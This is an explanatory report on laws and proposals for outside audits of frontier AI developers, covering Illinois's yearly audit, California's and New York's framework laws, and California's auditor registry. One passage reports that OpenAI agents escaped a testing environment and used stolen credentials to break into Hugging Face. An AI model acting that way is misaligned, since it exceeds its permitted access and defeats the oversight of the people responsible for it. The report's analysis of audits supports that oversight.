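# Third-party audits of frontier AI developers: laws, proposals and the role of internal audit

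## What an audit of an AI developer is, and who can carry one out

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an outside body checks the company against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can use. Frontier developers are the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Governments and researchers worry that these models could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or could escape their developers' control. Laws and bills in Illinois, California, the US Congress and the European Union require, or would require, frontier developers to let outsiders examine how they manage these dangers.

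Outside audits are routine in other industries. Accounting firms examine the books of listed companies, and independent laboratories test consumer products. But in January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that rigorous auditing of frontier AI developers did not yet exist, apart from a handful of early trials.

### Evaluation, verification, audit and certification

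People use these four words loosely, but the laws depend on the differences between them. Suppose a developer announces that, before releasing any model, it tests whether the model can help with biological weapons.

An evaluation measures a particular model. For example, an evaluator might ask the model questions about handling dangerous pathogens, score the answers, and perhaps compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine. The result doesn't show whether the developer tested its other models, or tested them in time.

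Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. In its announcement, the developer claims that the tests took place, that they covered every model, and that they came before release. A verifier would want a complete list of released models, including small versions and variants made for single customers, and would compare the dates on the test logs with the release dates. A verifier who knows no biology could still find a log dated a week after a model's launch, which would show that the announcement is false even if the model was harmless.

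An audit draws on both. As Brundage and colleagues define it, someone with the right qualifications systematically checks what an organization does, what it has recorded, the technology it uses and what it says about itself. The purpose is to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. For the biological tests, the auditor would start from the company's rule on testing, decide what evidence would show that staff followed it, collect logs, interview people, perhaps rerun a sample of the tests, and report a conclusion with its reasons and limits. The confidence that conclusion deserves depends on how deeply the auditor could look. Their paper proposes a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, to express that confidence.

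Certification is a formal statement by a recognized body that a company or product meets a standard, usually for a fixed period. An outside body has certified Anthropic, for example, under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. A certificate for biological-weapons testing would need an agreed standard for the tests, and evaluators still disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability. It could also become outdated quickly, because developers change their systems so often.

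Even specialists use the terms differently. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, use "review" when a company volunteers to have someone check whether it follows its own rules, and associate "compliance audit" with legal obligations. Brundage and colleagues call both kinds audits. "Assessment" covers all of these activities.

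### What an auditor examines, and the two questions

An auditor checking the developer's announcement could examine three different things. The first is the model alone, tested with its safeguards switched off to show what it can do. The second is the system customers use, which includes the model, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can operate, and the monitoring of user accounts. A model may contain a good deal of knowledge about pathogens while the system around it blocks nearly every attempt to extract it. The third and broadest is the organization, where the auditor looks at who decides that a model is ready, whether those people saw the test results, and how well the company protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

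Brundage and colleagues hold that the organization matters most, because a correct finding about a part can mislead people about the whole. They describe several ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
- The company relaxes a filter or adds a tool after the tests, so customers no longer use the configuration that the auditor saw.
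- A model refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat but contributes to harm once a developer builds it into software that chains many steps together.
- The public product is well defended and the weights are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters.

These are all reasons not to treat a good test score as a verdict on the company. They also make auditing slower and more intrusive, and there is little experience to build on. When Brundage and colleagues were writing, outside assessors had worked mostly on models, and the team knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

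Whatever is being audited, an auditor can assess compliance or adequacy. A compliance audit checks whether the company did what a law or its own published rules require. An adequacy assessment checks whether the company's measures are good enough to contain the risk, whatever the rules say. A company can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a developer's rules call for a fifty-question virology quiz before each release, and its staff give the quiz every time. The developer complies fully, but its testing is inadequate if the quiz cannot distinguish a model that summarizes a textbook from one that gives practical help. Another developer might breach its rules without doing any harm by skipping a required test on a model too weak to help anybody.

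Compliance is usually easier to determine because the criteria already exist, but the company may have written them. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review can become box-ticking when commitments are so vague that almost any conduct satisfies them. One of their examples is a line in Anthropic's safety policy saying the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, which it satisfies whether or not it consults an expert. They suggest conditional commitments instead, which name the circumstances in which the company must consult someone. Adequacy assessments avoid the problem of self-written rules but face a harder one, because the assessor needs a view of how much risk is tolerable and a reliable way to measure it.

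A company puts its written promises into practice through internal controls, which are the procedures, approvals and records it uses to make sure that its staff follow its rules. For the biological tests, the controls might include a register of all models, release software that blocks any model without a recorded test result, and a sign-off from someone outside the product team. An auditor can test these controls directly, for instance by picking ten releases and checking that each has a test result and a signature. Homewood and colleagues recommend that more ambitious reviews translate the company's framework into a list of such controls. In their minimal version, the reviewer works from the framework as written, which leaves much more to interpretation.

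### Who can do the checking

Many companies divide risk management according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. The first line is made up of the people who build and deliver the product and are responsible for its risks. At an AI developer, they include the researchers who train the model. The second line is made up of specialists in risk, compliance and security, who help and challenge the first. They might set the pass mark for the biological test or question a result. The third line is internal audit, a team that takes no part in core operations and checks the work of the other two. According to Chartered IIA's *Explained* (2020), management is responsible for managing risks, while internal audit reports directly to the governing body (in a company, the board of directors).

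Internal audit's direct reporting line to the board matters because non-executive directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they oversee. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that executives may tell a board what it wants to hear. A chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust that report and might add that the method behind it is flawed.

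Schuett also distinguishes this function from "internal audit" in the looser sense of any check that employees perform. A safety researcher who repeats a colleague's biological test has done an audit internally, but the result goes to the managers deciding on the release. Even a proper internal audit function can lose its independence because senior managers find informal ways to influence it, so Schuett treats outside auditors as an important complement. In the three lines model, outside auditors and government supervisors provide further assurance from outside the company.

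| Assessor | Who receives the findings | Position when checking the biological tests |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Managers | Know the tests and their faults best; work for the people who want to release the model |
| Internal audit function | The board, usually through its audit committee | Can compare internal records with what managers report; still employees of the company |
| Private outside auditor | Whoever the contract or the law names: managers and the board, sometimes a regulator, often the public in summary | Has no stake in the release; may depend on the company for access and fees |
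| Government body | The responsible agency, and the public as far as the law allows | Can act with public authority; often short of specialists |

No existing profession is fully suited to the private auditor's job. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm. They rate the four largest accounting firms highly for compliance work and handling secrets, but poorly for knowledge of frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities, know the technology well but had never carried out a compliance review at the time of the paper. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two kinds of firm, though this would complicate contracts and make it somewhat less clear who is responsible for the result.

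Governments already do some of the testing. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that public agencies can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the auditing, and they dislike giving one institution so much power over AI. They favor the arrangement used in financial auditing, where private firms examine the companies and public authorities set the rules, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones. However, an auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to keep the client happy. One of the main differences among the laws and bills is therefore who chooses and pays the auditor.

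### Why outsiders at all

The developer's own staff know the technology and have the records, so using outside auditors needs a justification. One reason to use them is that, according to Homewood and colleagues, the people who carry out a company's safety rules have information that nearly everyone else lacks, including customers, governments, rival developers, most of the company's employees and even its board. In the example, only a handful of people know whether the tests covered every model. One developer's untrue claim could also weaken another's safeguards, because some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define the risk they will accept partly by reference to what their rivals have released.

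The developer also gains from releasing its systems. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that compete on capability, speed and market position while judging whether their own systems are too dangerous to sell. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a launch early. This can distort the result even when everyone is honest, since close-knit teams also tend to dismiss their own doubts.

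Outsiders who are given access have so far worked largely on the developer's terms. At the end of 2025, by the same account, most could only send questions to a model and read the answers. They rarely had more than a few weeks with it, and often only days. Confidential contracts governed what they could examine and publish, and Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testers without naming them. An evaluator in that position can report a problem it finds, but it can hardly confirm a claim about every model the developer has, because it has no way of knowing which models it was not shown.

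Outside scrutiny carries risks. Reviewers may leak what they learn, and Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may hold back for fear of retaliation or lawsuits. A lenient auditor may pass a company that should fail, which would raise confidence without improving safety. Outside auditors also need sound tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) expects outside assessors to have fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than internal reviewers, but stresses that it is still hard to build evaluations that measure what they are supposed to measure. The case for outsiders is therefore strongest for claims like "every model, before release", where the records exist and outsiders only need access to them. When they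 judge whether a company's practices are adequate, outsiders bring a fresh view but face the same measurement problem as the company.

### The frontier AI framework: published, but not audited

Most of the proposed compliance audits would use the developer's frontier AI framework as a yardstick. This is the written protocol in which a company explains how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Companies began to write such documents voluntarily, and twelve had published one by May 2025. California then made them compulsory for the largest developers with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the duty falls on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers,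 among other things:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that follow;
- the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- the internal governance that makes sure staff carry all this out.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

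New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same content as California's law. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states require the same frameworks and release reports, and that enforcement in New York is to begin in January 2027.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the thinking behind California's SB 53. The state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit, and New York's legislators dropped that requirement from earlier drafts of their act (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI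 Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Both acts require a developer to describe its approach to using third parties and, when it releases a model, to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The wording apparently allows a developer to answer that they took no part. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for each later one, from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The attorney general must first learn of the failure, and the act requires no auditor's report that could reveal it.

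## Illinois: a yearly outside audit of compliance

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. From 2028, the largest frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the law as very similar in scope and substance to those in California and New York, with the audit as the prominent exception.

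### Earlier attempts

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which required a yearly compliance audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He mainly objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A draft of SB 53, which became law in California in 2025, also required audits. Legislators removed the requirement that September, shortly before the final votes, after technology companies argued that compulsory audits were too burdensome.

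*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York initially passed an audit requirement in its RAISE Act, then dropped it during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. MultiState says the requirement was in earlier drafts of the act, so accounts differ on when it was dropped.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), a forerunner of SB 315, would have required a yearly audit against the developer's own safety protocol. Representative Daniel Didech introduced it in February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) records four floor amendments to SB 315 before the Senate vote of May 21, 2026, the first of which replaced the entire bill.

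Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Three technology trade groups opposed it: NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress. They called the audit premature because there were no certified auditors, audit methods or settled safety standards. The NYU center replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the legal duty will create demand for the missing expertise. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG.

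### Which companies, and from when

The audit requirement applies to companies that meet the same two thresholds as in California. They must have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a "frontier model"), and they and their affiliates must have had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Frontier developers with less revenue must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, but they do not need a framework or an audit.

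Law firms have published conflicting summaries of the dates. Cooley says the law takes effect on January 1, 2028. DLA Piper says January 1, 2027, and mentions a delay only for the audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) put the start of both the framework and the audit in 2028.

The enrolled text, the version the legislature sent to the governor, supports this last reading. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duty to write, publish and follow a framework begins on January 1, 2028 (section 10(a)). The audit duty begins on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later (section 10(d)).

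Transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections and the ban on misleading statements have no separate start date, so they apply from 2027. For one year, Illinois will therefore require large developers to summarize risk assessments carried out under a framework that the state doesn't yet require them to have. This probably matters little in practice, because California has required companies of this size to have a framework since January 2026.

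The first audits could cover little conduct, because the Act doesn't set the period an audit must cover or a deadline for finishing it. An auditor who starts early in 2028 will be able to review only a few weeks of conduct under the Illinois framework duty.

### What the auditor checks

The summaries also disagree about the yardstick. Levi and colleagues and Cooley describe an audit of compliance with the Act as a whole, while the NYU center describes one of compliance with the developer's own framework. Neither description is quite right. The text of the Illinois General Assembly requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10. That section obliges a large frontier developer to:

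- publish a framework that covers ten topics, and implement and comply with it;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model;
- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months;
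- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

The auditor therefore checks the company mostly, but not only, against the framework. Suppose a company announces that its new model passed every test for help with biological weapons, when it failed two. The auditor should report this even if the framework has no rule about announcements, because section 10 forbids the false statement.

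Other duties fall outside the audit. Section 15 gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Section 10(d) would not require an auditor to mention a report filed two weeks late. But the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents. If the developer promises prompt reporting in the framework, a late report breaches the framework and the auditor has to consider it.

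The framework must also cover the risks of a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. A break-in like this might not count as a critical safety incident in Illinois, since three of the four kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. An auditor could still compare how the company ran the test with what it promised in its framework.

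The audit covers only compliance. The framework must describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before releasing a model. The auditor checks that the company carried out this review as described, but doesn't have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate.

### The auditor's independence and access

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest", and it doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling the same client other services, keeping the client for many years or sending its staff to work there afterwards. Researchers have studied auditors' dependence on clients in other industries.

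An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, similar to the pairing Homewood and colleagues suggest. Illinois has no register of auditors like California's, so the developer is the first to judge whether a firm is competent.

The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have a body of rules by that name, but there is no equivalent for frontier AI audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act, could issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Without guidance, one auditor might read the company's policies and interview two managers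 while another checks the test logs for fifty releases, and both could claim to have followed best practice.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. This is much more than outside testers have usually received. But the developer may require the auditor to read the documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Strict limits on notes would make it hard for a second auditor to recheck the first auditor's work. The access clause does not mention staff interviews or model testing, and the Act has no procedure for settling disputes over what is reasonably necessary. An auditor who was refused something important could disclose the gap, because the report must describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed.

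### The report and the internal controls

The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10. If there were material deviations, the auditor describes and explains them and adds any recommendations for improving compliance. The lead auditor signs the report, which also names the people who worked on the audit and discloses their conflicts of interest and how the firm manages them. The words "substantially" and "material" leave much to judgment. If a developer skipped a required test for one of its forty models, an auditor might reasonably treat the lapse as minor if the model was weak, but as material if it was the most capable.

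The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including how the developer designates and empowers the senior people responsible for implementation. The clause covers implementation by employees and contractors too. The Act doesn't define "internal controls". DLA Piper takes "implementation" to mean putting the framework into practice, which fits the rest of the section.

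For the testing rule in the earlier example, the auditor would first ask which senior person is responsible for it, and whether that person can hold back a release or only advise the product team. The auditor would then examine the release software, the register of models and the training that contractors receive. These checks could reveal a weakness before it causes a breach. For example, if a company tested every model this year only because one conscientious employee kept a private list, the auditor could report full compliance but a poor control.

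The Act doesn't require an internal audit function, and a company can't use one to satisfy the audit requirement, because the auditor must be a third party. The closest provision requires the framework to describe "internal governance practices" that ensure its implementation. A developer could include an internal audit function among these practices, and the external auditor would then have to check that the function existed and worked as the framework described. A developer could instead rely on a compliance officer who reports to the chief executive. The auditor might criticize that arrangement in the assessment of controls, but the Act doesn't prohibit it.

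### Publication and redaction

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a short overview of the findings and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

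The two state offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted report. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently expected the state might sometimes obtain one. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

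A voluntary assessment shows how much redaction can remove. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to Anthropic, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence was missing. In Illinois, the developer explains its own redactions, and the Act gives the auditor no separate right to comment on them.

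### Penalties

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped, as in New York, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer can be penalized if it fails to have an audit, publish or transmit a required document, or report a critical safety incident, or if it makes a forbidden false statement or breaches its own framework. The maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies.

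An unfavorable audit report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, and the developer has no express duty to adopt the recommendations. But the report could give the attorney general evidence of a breach that would otherwise stay inside the company. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports "may inadvertently become roadmaps for regulators". The penalty clause covers only developers, so the Act itself sets no fine for a careless auditor.

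Federal law could change these arrangements. Illinois must designate any federal rules that meet its conditions, which include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer may then follow those rules instead. Congress could also override the Act. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Illinois was pressing ahead six months after President Trump had warned states not to regulate AI.

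### A vague framework is easy to comply with

The developer's framework supplies most of the audit criteria, so the box-ticking that Homewood and colleagues warn about is a real danger in Illinois. For example, two developers might both worry about biological weapons. One might write in its framework, "We conduct appropriate testing before major releases." The other might promise that before every release, at least thirty volunteers will attempt a laboratory planning task with the model's help, and that it will delay the release if they do much better than a group using only a search engine.

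If the first developer gives its model a short quiz, the auditor will find a record of the quiz and a manager's note calling it appropriate, and will have little basis for reporting a breach. If the second developer runs its full trial but recruits only twenty-six volunteers for one release, it has plainly departed from its framework, and the auditor may have to report a material deviation. The second developer risks a penalty even though it knows far more about its model, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to commit only to "appropriate testing" next time.

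The Act limits this tactic only slightly. A framework that omitted one of the ten topics, such as the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, would violate section 10. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and the Act sets no minimum level of detail. The NYU center, which supports the law, is also concerned about vague commitments and wants other states to set substantive standards for frameworks.

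Supporters can reply that publishing a report every year will press developers to be more specific. Auditors who must describe their methods will find it awkward to keep explaining how anyone could test for "appropriate" conduct. Customers and journalists can compare companies' reports. A company that weakens a precise promise must publish the change and justify it. These pressures are plausible, but nobody can observe them until the first reports appear. They also depend on auditors being willing to embarrass a paying client and on redactions leaving enough to compare.

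A New York bill, S10373, addresses vague frameworks more directly. Senator Gounardes introduced it in May 2026, and it would add yearly outside verification to the RAISE Act. The verifier would have to identify where a framework needs more clarity and detail (New York State Senate, 2026). The developer wouldn't have to make the changes, but it could no longer count on a clean report if its framework was vague.

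| | Illinois Act | New York S10373 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main yardstick | Section 10, including the developer's framework | The developer's framework |
| Vague wording | No express duty to report it | Verifier must identify it |
| Redactions to the developer's published documents | Developer explains them | Verifier checks that they are lawful |
| Who may do the work | Any competent firm without a financial interest | The same at first; only state-accredited verifiers from 2029 |
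| Who publishes the summary | Developer, within 30 days | Verifier, within 60 days |
| State access to the full report | No explicit right | Yes, on request |

S10373 would also have the verifier compare the company's public statements about catastrophic risk with the findings. The state could bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs at a frontier developer for a time after they leave. Unlike Illinois, the bill would require publication of only a summary, not a redacted report.

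### Models below the 10^26 threshold

Some of the most capable models may fall outside the Act because their developers have learned to train them with less computing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which he attributes to rapid progress in training methods. Some of these models advanced the state of the art, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

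The Act adds the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to those of the original training run. A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations at first and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26 and be a frontier model. This rule doesn't close the gap, because Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

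Anthropic probably isn't exempt. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold, even one it never releases. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, and a commenter in the LessWrong thread considers it consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more compute. If any model did, and Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer in 2028, the company will need a framework and a yearly audit.

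The exemption applies model by model. Companies have to apply their framework and issue transparency reports only for frontier models, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers only incidents involving a frontier model. An auditor would therefore have no clear duty to check how a company tested a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, even if it were more capable than an older model above the threshold. The Act encourages companies to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold but doesn't require it. A company may extend its framework to all its models, but it's uncertain whether the state could then penalize a lapse involving one below the threshold.

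A company is exempt from the audit, however much it earns, if all its models stay below 10^26 operations. Better training methods will make it easier to stay below that threshold. If they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a quarter, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would take 7.5 × 10^25. The Act would no longer cover that model, even though it would be just as dangerous.

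The obvious remedy is a lower threshold, but that has opponents. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former Trump adviser, objects that a federal cutoff of 10^25 operations could burden smaller developers and favor richer laboratories. The objection is weaker for Illinois's audits, because the $500 million revenue test would still exempt small companies, although they would take on the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer. From January 2029, the emergency management agency must report each year on any changes it recommends to the Act, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

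## California: official standing for private AI auditors

California has regulated AI auditors but left audits voluntary, whereas Illinois requires audits and lets the developer judge who is competent to carry them out. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that the state's Government Operations Agency will administer. Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) requires the agency to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies with recognized expertise in assessing AI risks. Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates a public AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out a "covered AI audit" from that date.

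Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a developer to undergo an audit, so the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly provides that no company has to hire an IVO or have a covered audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains no audit requirement for developers either.

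Some California legislators have wanted to go further and require audits. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that July, lists bills on frontier models, automated decisions, health care and companion chatbots that at some stage contained an audit requirement. None had become law with the requirement intact. Trade associations had raised objections much like those in Illinois, and the committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules on who may audit and how.

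### What counts as a covered AI audit

Both laws define a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI system or model and needs in order to comply with state law. If a developer commits in its framework to testing models before release, software that blocks the release of untested models is one such control, because SB 53 makes the framework binding. An outside firm that checks whether the software works would be doing a covered audit, even if the developer hired it voluntarily. A laboratory that only measures how well the model answers questions about pathogens probably wouldn't be, since it examines the model and not the controls.

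"State law" presumably means California law, because auditors must list the California laws they work under when registering. If so, an audit done only to comply with Illinois law would fall outside the definition.

Legislators changed the definition late. The version in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* covered only audits that a state statute required, which would have left the registry with little to regulate. As late as August 24, 2026, the definition in SB 813 was based on whether the model itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final wording covers voluntary audits but focuses on controls, which is closer to the work accounting firms already do.

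The position of specialist evaluators is also awkward. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. But another clause lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law, so a group that only tests models can apparently qualify. Anthropic relied on this division of labor when it supported SB 813, saying that auditors check the controls, while IVOs have the technical skill to assess the models themselves.

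### Gaining and losing designation

SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. The agency then has a year to publish its application requirements and criteria. It must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system or model, and identify the metrics and methods behind the assessment;
- employs or engages people with enough technical expertise;
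- identifies and manages conflicts of interest, including financial relationships that could affect its judgment;
- has no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses, and reaches its conclusions free of that company's control.

The agency will have to turn these headings into tests. It might have to decide, for instance, whether an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer is independent. The law allows an IVO to take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. As in Illinois, this prevents success fees but doesn't remove an assessor's interest in being hired again. California's ASSURE Act would address this by having the state assign evaluators.

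The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that account for failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The January 2026 version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would also have let the state revoke a designation if a model the IVO had verified caused the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to check for. The signed law omits this ground. The omission is defensible, since even a careful assessor can miss a rare failure, but it means the agency will have to find fault with the IVO's own conduct.

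Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, governance and funding. Earlier drafts also required aggregate findings about developers, but the law doesn't require IVOs to report any findings. It doesn't give them a right to see developers' records, and it doesn't set aside any work that only they can do. For now, designation is mainly a mark of quality that an assessor can show to clients. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would license verification organizations.

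### What registered auditors must do

Joining the registry is easier than becoming an IVO. An auditor files its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The procedure lists the standards the auditor applies and gives the basis for any claims about accuracy. AB 1405 does not provide for an examination, and the agency must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement.

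The law regulates registered auditors mostly through rules on their conduct. They must follow widely recognized industry standards where these exist, and assign a team with the skills for the job. After each covered audit, they must give the client a signed report that sets out the scope, the results with supporting documentation, possible remedies for each deficiency, and whether the client has followed its internal safety standards. The report must also disclose material gaps in the auditor's access, which would include never having seen the client's unreleased models.

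Under AB 1405, only the client has a right to the audit report. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting evidence for ten years, but no one is required to publish the report or send it to the state. The public may therefore never learn of a finding, for example that a developer's release software let six untested models through.

The rules on conflicts of interest are more detailed than those in Illinois. A registered auditor:

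- can't audit a client if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although an ordinary audit fee doesn't count by itself;
- can't evaluate its own work, including any control or assessment that it materially designed or operated for the client;
- can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit;
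- must keep its staff from seeking or accepting a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client until 12 months after the audit. The signed law dropped that rule, so a lead auditor could start salary talks with a client within days of finishing the audit report.

Licensed accountants must register too, but they satisfy the report and independence requirements by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The agency can remove other auditors from the registry and refer them to the attorney general for any violation, after giving them written notice and a chance to correct or contest it. AB 1405 sets no fines and states no penalty for a firm that never registers, so the state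 would have to act against such a firm under some other law.

The agency expects the registry to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. Registration fees can't exceed the reasonable cost of running it, but if a hundred firms registered and split the full cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, a serious expense for a small group of evaluators.

### Internal auditors and firms that run internal audit

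AB 1405 doesn't mention internal audit, but read literally, it requires some internal audit teams to register, which they probably couldn't do. From 2029, no "person" may conduct a covered AI audit without registering. On that reading, the ban applies to a developer's internal audit team when it tests the release software, because the team is examining a control that the company needs for compliance. But the registry is for AI auditors, whom the law defines as those who assess a system or model "on behalf of a third party", and internal auditors work for the company they assess. They would also struggle to meet the rule against employment relationships that impair independence.

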